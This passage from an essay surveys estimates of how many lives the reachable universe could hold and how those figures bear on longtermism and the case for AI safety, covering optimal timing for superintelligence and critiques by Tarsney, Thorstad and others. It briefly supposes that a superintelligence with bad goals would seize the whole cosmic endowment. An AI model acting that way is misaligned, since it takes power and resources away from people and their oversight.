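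If biological and digital civilizations both use all the starlight, digital minds add ten orders of magnitude to the total. About six come from replacing 20 million watts of sunlight per person with 20 watts of power per mind. The other four depend on cutting that to 4 milliwatts.

Newberry also uses the 20-watt method and gets the same result, 10^54 digital lives for the reachable universe. The agreement is partly luck, because Newberry counts two to four times as many stars as Bostrom but uses only 1% of their light. Newberry also assumes the stars shine for 2.5 trillion years, about eighty times as long as Bostrom does. At 1% of the Sun's power, that adds up to 3 × 10^44 joules per star, more than twice what the Sun will emit in its lifetime.

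Newberry's biological total of about 10^45 seems to contain an error. Newberry allows for 2 × 10^19 lives per century around the Sun and 10^11 stars in the Milky Way. These multiply to 2 × 10^30 lives per century, but the report gives 10^25. Correcting this raises the total to about 10^50.

### What could raise the total

Starlight is a small part of the energy within reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass as energy, and that the stars within reach at 99% of light speed have a mass of 1.9 × 10^50 kilograms. Converting all of that mass to energy would yield 1.7 × 10^67 joules, about 850 times Bostrom's energy budget. Including gas and dark matter would raise the gain to about 100,000-fold, but nobody knows how to extract energy from dark matter. Newberry suggests dropping ordinary matter into black holes, which might release far more energy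 from it than stars do.

Reversible computing could raise the total further. A computer can save every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state, so it only has to erase the inputs and outputs. Errors limit the gain, because correcting them requires erasing bits. If a machine had to erase one bit for every million steps, Bostrom's total would rise to 10^64.

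A much larger gain might come from waiting. The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.67 × 10^−30 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that an accelerating universe produces at its horizon. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can at today's background temperature. They propose that alien civilizations may be "aestivating", or staying dormant until the universe cools, which would explain why we don't see them.

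In their more realistic scenario, a civilization operates at 10^−8 K. By converting the usable matter of one supercluster into energy, it could perform 10^93 bit erasures, enough for 10^66 of Bostrom's emulated lives. It would use only 10^10 watts, about as much as a large power plant produces, and last 5.7 × 10^44 years. If protons decay, matter would not survive that long. Using the same energy within 10^33 years would warm the civilization to 7.6 millionths of a kelvin and reduce erasures to about 10^90 (the paper prints 10^80, but its inputs give 10^90).

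Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting until the universe cools. The energy requirement of kT ln 2 per erased bit applies when a computer dumps its waste heat into surroundings at temperature T, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that those surroundings must be the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues argue that the resource a civilization uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

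They illustrate this with a hot body and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasures and move the unwanted entropy into the colder body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of erasures depends only on the two bodies. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, so a civilization can compute now without reducing how much it can compute later, as long as it keeps the entropy in matter it controls. Waiting begins to help only after the civilization has taken over all accessible matter and used up every temperature difference within it.

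This objection weakens the explanation for missing aliens more than the case for a higher total. In Bennett and colleagues' model, once the matter has reached a single temperature, it allows more erasures as the background gets colder. By their reasoning, a Dyson sphere that radiates at 300 K is wasteful because it releases entropy while the sky is still relatively warm. But they doubt that this later gain would be achievable in a realistic universe, where insulation is imperfect and the thinning background absorbs heat ever more slowly.

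Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated an upper limit on computation for a civilization that brings all its energy to one place. In their scenario, machines spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the cosmic horizon is close enough for the beams to return, and expansion reduces their energy to an eighth on average, so 1/64 of the energy arrives, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. At the final horizon temperature, that is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits, or about 10^93 emulated lives. A correction for the matter in today's universe would roughly double the energy.

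Krauss and Starkman's ceiling is 35 orders of magnitude above Bostrom's 10^85 operations. Roughly three of those orders come from using matter instead of starlight, and the other 32 come from computing at the horizon temperature instead of 300 K. The ceiling isn't an absolute limit on his total, because he adds up lives in galaxies that will eventually lose contact with one another, while Krauss and Starkman count only what one observer could process. They also assume that processing each bit takes at least the Landauer minimum of energy, which reversible steps could avoid.

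## From possible lives to the case for AI safety

Bostrom's totals affect present decisions through expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. If the future could hold 10^58 good lives, an action that makes that future very slightly more likely has an enormous expected value. Longtermists, who think that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future, often reason this way.

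### Delay against risk

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even if every second of delay means 10^29 fewer lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can hasten or delay space settlement by years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, would forfeit nearly everything. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he judged that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At Ord's loss rate of one part in 5 billion a year, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

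The number of lives cancels out of this comparison because the delay and the catastrophe each eliminate a fraction of the same total. The argument depends on a long future but not on Dyson spheres, so it works equally well for 10^35 people on planets and 10^58 emulations.

The conclusion changes if only existing people count, a position philosophers call person-affecting. Extinction would then take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person, which Bostrom considered a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease. But some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, and delay would deprive many of them of that chance. Someone who holds this view would therefore have to balance safety against speed.

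Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting view to AI. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence with the right goals could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy rises when

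(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, k is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400). For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the formula gives eight months. For a 50% risk it gives about nine years. Bostrom also models a burst of safety progress once human-level AI exists and researchers can study the real system. He often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

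Anyone who counts future generations should wait much longer. For them, delay is worthwhile until another year of waiting lowers the risk by less than the share of reachable galaxies lost that year. With the same 20% risk falling by 10% a year, that takes about 175 years. If each year also brings a one-in-10,000 chance of some other existential catastrophe, the best delay is about 51 years. A higher background danger shortens it further. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

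Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future people and digital minds, so the cosmic endowment plays no part in it. He says in a preface to the online version that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it for later work that "might never get done". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that this omission makes haste look better than it is, and that many people care about future generations. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone gambles on superintelligence.

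### Why the endowment matters for AI

After most kinds of human extinction, the stars would go unused. But matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so the probe-launching machine in *Superintelligence* would probably try to acquire them. If its goals were bad for us, it might use the whole endowment and produce nothing that we would value.

Bostrom had made a more modest claim about the stakes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines. The claim assumes 10^16 more lives on Earth over the next billion years, the figure that he later used for each habitable planet. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least

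10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives.

This calculation does not assume space travel, emulations or Dyson spheres. Using 10^58 lives would raise the answer to 10^50, but the smaller figure is already large enough to support the case if the method is sound.

### Tarsney's test

The 2013 calculation assumes that survival now secures the next billion years. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), drops this assumption and compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of life in good health. The other is reducing existential risk over the next thousand years.

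Tarsney chooses a deliberately low figure for how much $1 million could reduce the risk. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. That would take 10^16 hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours, so the donor's share is

0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^−14.

The benefit may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that the money helped to save. If humanity had died out instead, another species or an alien civilization might have taken its place anyway. Tarsney combines the yearly rate of all such events into one number, r, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the donation is

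p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛn) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the 2 × 10^−14 above, vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star, and n is the number of stars settled by time t. Settlement spreads at a tenth of light speed, so n grows roughly with the cube of time.

For vₛ, Tarsney supposes that an average star supports 3 × 10^8 people without Dyson spheres, and he uses Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10^25 people with them. Bostrom's figure is also close to the number a star could support at 20 watts per mind.

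Without Dyson spheres, reducing existential risk beats the health programmes if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If humanity never leaves the solar system, r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in about 80 million years. Tarsney finds the higher threshold plausible but far from certain, and the lower one extremely demanding. If Dyson spheres were certain, reducing existential risk would be about a billion times better than the health programmes even at r = 1% a year.

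Since nobody knows these numbers, Tarsney then assigns small probabilities to the favourable cases. In every row below, space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and r is 0.001 a year unless otherwise stated.

| Further assumption | Value compared with health programmes | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000012 | |
| One-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most 0.000001 | 47 | |
| One-in-a-million chance of Dyson spheres | 1,110 | 11,100 |
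| Both chances together | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^12 |

The last column corrects what appears to be a slip. Tarsney's unit of value is 10,000 QALYs, so 10^25 people per star should produce 10^25 ÷ 10^4 = 10^21 units a year. He uses 10^20, and the journal version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* repeats that figure. The correction makes the Dyson sphere results ten times larger and strengthens his conclusion.

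The row without Dyson spheres is more informative. It assumes ordinary people living on ordinary planets, and even then a small chance that civilization becomes very stable is enough for risk reduction to outperform the alternative by a factor of 47. Dyson spheres widen that margin enormously, but the case for risk reduction doesn't depend on them.

An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of Dyson spheres might be as low as 10^−1000. At that probability, 10^58 lives would contribute 10^−942 of a life to the expected total. Tarsney considers the reviewer's estimate overconfident, though he accepts that such judgements are partly subjective. His position is the stronger one, because a swarm of collectors breaks no known physical law and a probability of 10^−1000 makes no allowance for the possibility that the reviewer's reasoning is mistaken.

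### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks that longtermists still overestimate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they overlook how risk accumulates. Bostrom's 10^−8 is a change in the risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century could be at most about 1.8 × 10^−6 (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^−6). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher. We can do much less about the risk in later centuries than about the risk in our own.

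Background risk matters for a similar reason, because a person saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. Using their highest figure for that risk, 2% a century, they put the cost at 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates the cost, assuming that total existential risk is 20% a century and that the money lowers the biological risk only in this century. The cost rises to $250 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. High estimates of existential risk therefore weaken the case for reducing it, unless the risk later falls.

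Thorstad's remaining objection is that Bostrom counts how many people a place could support, but birth rates are falling, and many countries already have too few births to keep their populations steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even settlers in space might not fill each planet and move on at once. If they advance five light years every thousand years, Tarsney's threshold for r falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 a year. With this slower expansion and r at the old threshold, the health programmes would be about 4,700 times better than reducing risk (Thorstad says 500).

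The population objection is much weaker against Bostrom's digital total, because people can copy software without raising children. Thorstad accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space.

The main reply to the other two objections is that existential risk may soon fall and stay low, an idea known as the time of perils. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates how this would change the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from a starting risk of 20% a century. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 times as much as the present century. If the danger lasts twenty centuries instead, the cut is worth only three times as much as the present century. If the risk drops after two centuries but only to 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 times as much.

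Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe enough. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of one entity that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission for AI safety because *Superintelligence* describes such a system. If a well-designed superintelligence could protect its civilization for billions of years, getting its goals right would matter far more than preventing one of many catastrophes. If it could not, most of the 10^58 lives would probably never exist.

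### Tiny chances, digital minds and extra people

Expected value reasoning can lead to strange conclusions when a tiny probability multiplies a huge payoff. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for your wallet today. If the promised reward is large enough, even a minuscule chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing it over. Tarsney worries that his own result has the same flaw, because the advantage of reducing risk could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less.

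Part of the reply is that the donor's chance of success is tiny because the donation is tiny. Voters decide an election together even though a single vote rarely does, and Tarsney's 2 × 10^−14 is likewise one share of a percentage point. This reply doesn't work for a payoff that depends on a one-in-a-million chance of Dyson spheres, because more donors would not raise that chance. Tarsney has also argued that when we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains, even someone who normally ignores tiny chances should sometimes act on them. He considers his $1 million example a borderline case.

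Emulations may not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences. In reply, David Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would keep behaving normally and reporting the same experiences, so it is hard to say when consciousness could have disappeared.

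Giving emulations a 10% chance of being conscious would reduce the expected total only from 10^58 to 10^57. But Tarsney, crediting the philosopher Hilary Greaves, notes that it is less clear we should multiply by a probability if the uncertainty is about which beings matter morally, rather than about a fact we could discover. Excluding emulations entirely would still leave Bostrom's estimate of 10^43 people in space habitats.

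A deeper objection is that creating happy people may not be good in itself. On this view, called neutrality, we have reason to improve people's lives but no reason to create more happy people. The 10^58 possible future lives then give us no reason to prevent extinction. Defenders of larger populations reply that neutrality leads to contradictions. If "neutral" means "exactly as good as creating no one", then creating a person with a fairly good life is exactly as good as creating the same person with an excellent life, yet the excellent life is plainly better. Neutralists can answer that adding a person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before, but they must then explain how to compare such outcomes.

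Extra lives could also be bad. Bostrom assumed that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could make its members' lives worth living. Tarsney considers a civilization that drifts between good and bad values, so its expected worth is close to zero. He thinks it would be an odd coincidence for the good and bad to cancel almost exactly. His argument doesn't rule out a future that is bad on balance, which a larger endowment would make worse.

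### The political objection

Other critics worry about what people will do with such numbers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that longtermism belongs to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They think these ideologies drive the race to build human-level AI, and that this race harms marginalized people and concentrates power while promising a utopia. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that visions of space empires and digital immortality rest on poor science and help technology billionaires justify their power.

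The strongest support for this objection comes from Bostrom's own arithmetic. If 10^16 lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Nobody could measure so small a change, so anyone could claim to bring it about and use that claim to excuse almost any harm to people alive today. Häggström, who shares Bostrom's concern about AI, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that he felt "extremely uneasy" about the 2013 claim as a possible guide to policy. Doubting the underlying ethics may not be enough to avoid this reasoning. Tarsney points out that if we also use expected value to choose between moral theories, a theory that counts every future life can outweigh all the others even if we give it little credence.

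Defenders answer that a large benefit doesn't justify causing harm. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations which seem to justify harmful acts are almost always mistaken, and that such acts may be wrong even when the calculation is correct. Defenders can also point out that Bostrom's 2003 argument favours caution over speed, while his paper in favour of moving quickly leaves the endowment out. These are good answers to the charge that longtermism licenses atrocities, but they do less to answer the complaint that speculative figures draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

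### Concern about AI without the endowment

The case for AI safety can start from the eight billion people alive now. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that AI kills them would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 3.2 billion years of life at 40 years each. At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per year of life, that reduction would be worth spending $320 billion on.

Whether AI safety beats other causes on this basis depends on how much the money lowers extinction risk. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower it by one percentage point. At that rate, if the danger falls within the lifetimes of people now alive, $1 million would save them 32,000 years of life, three times as many as the health programmes save. Under Tarsney's own very cautious estimate, that $1 million lowers the risk by 2 × 10^−14, it would save about two days.

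Existing people therefore have a strong reason to want AI made safe, but a weaker reason to wait decades for it, since most of them would die before it arrived. The case for a long delay depends on counting future generations, though far fewer people than Bostrom counts. Even if humanity had only a billion years left on Earth and never settled space, a 20% risk from AI that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about 160 years, provided nothing else threatened humanity during that time.
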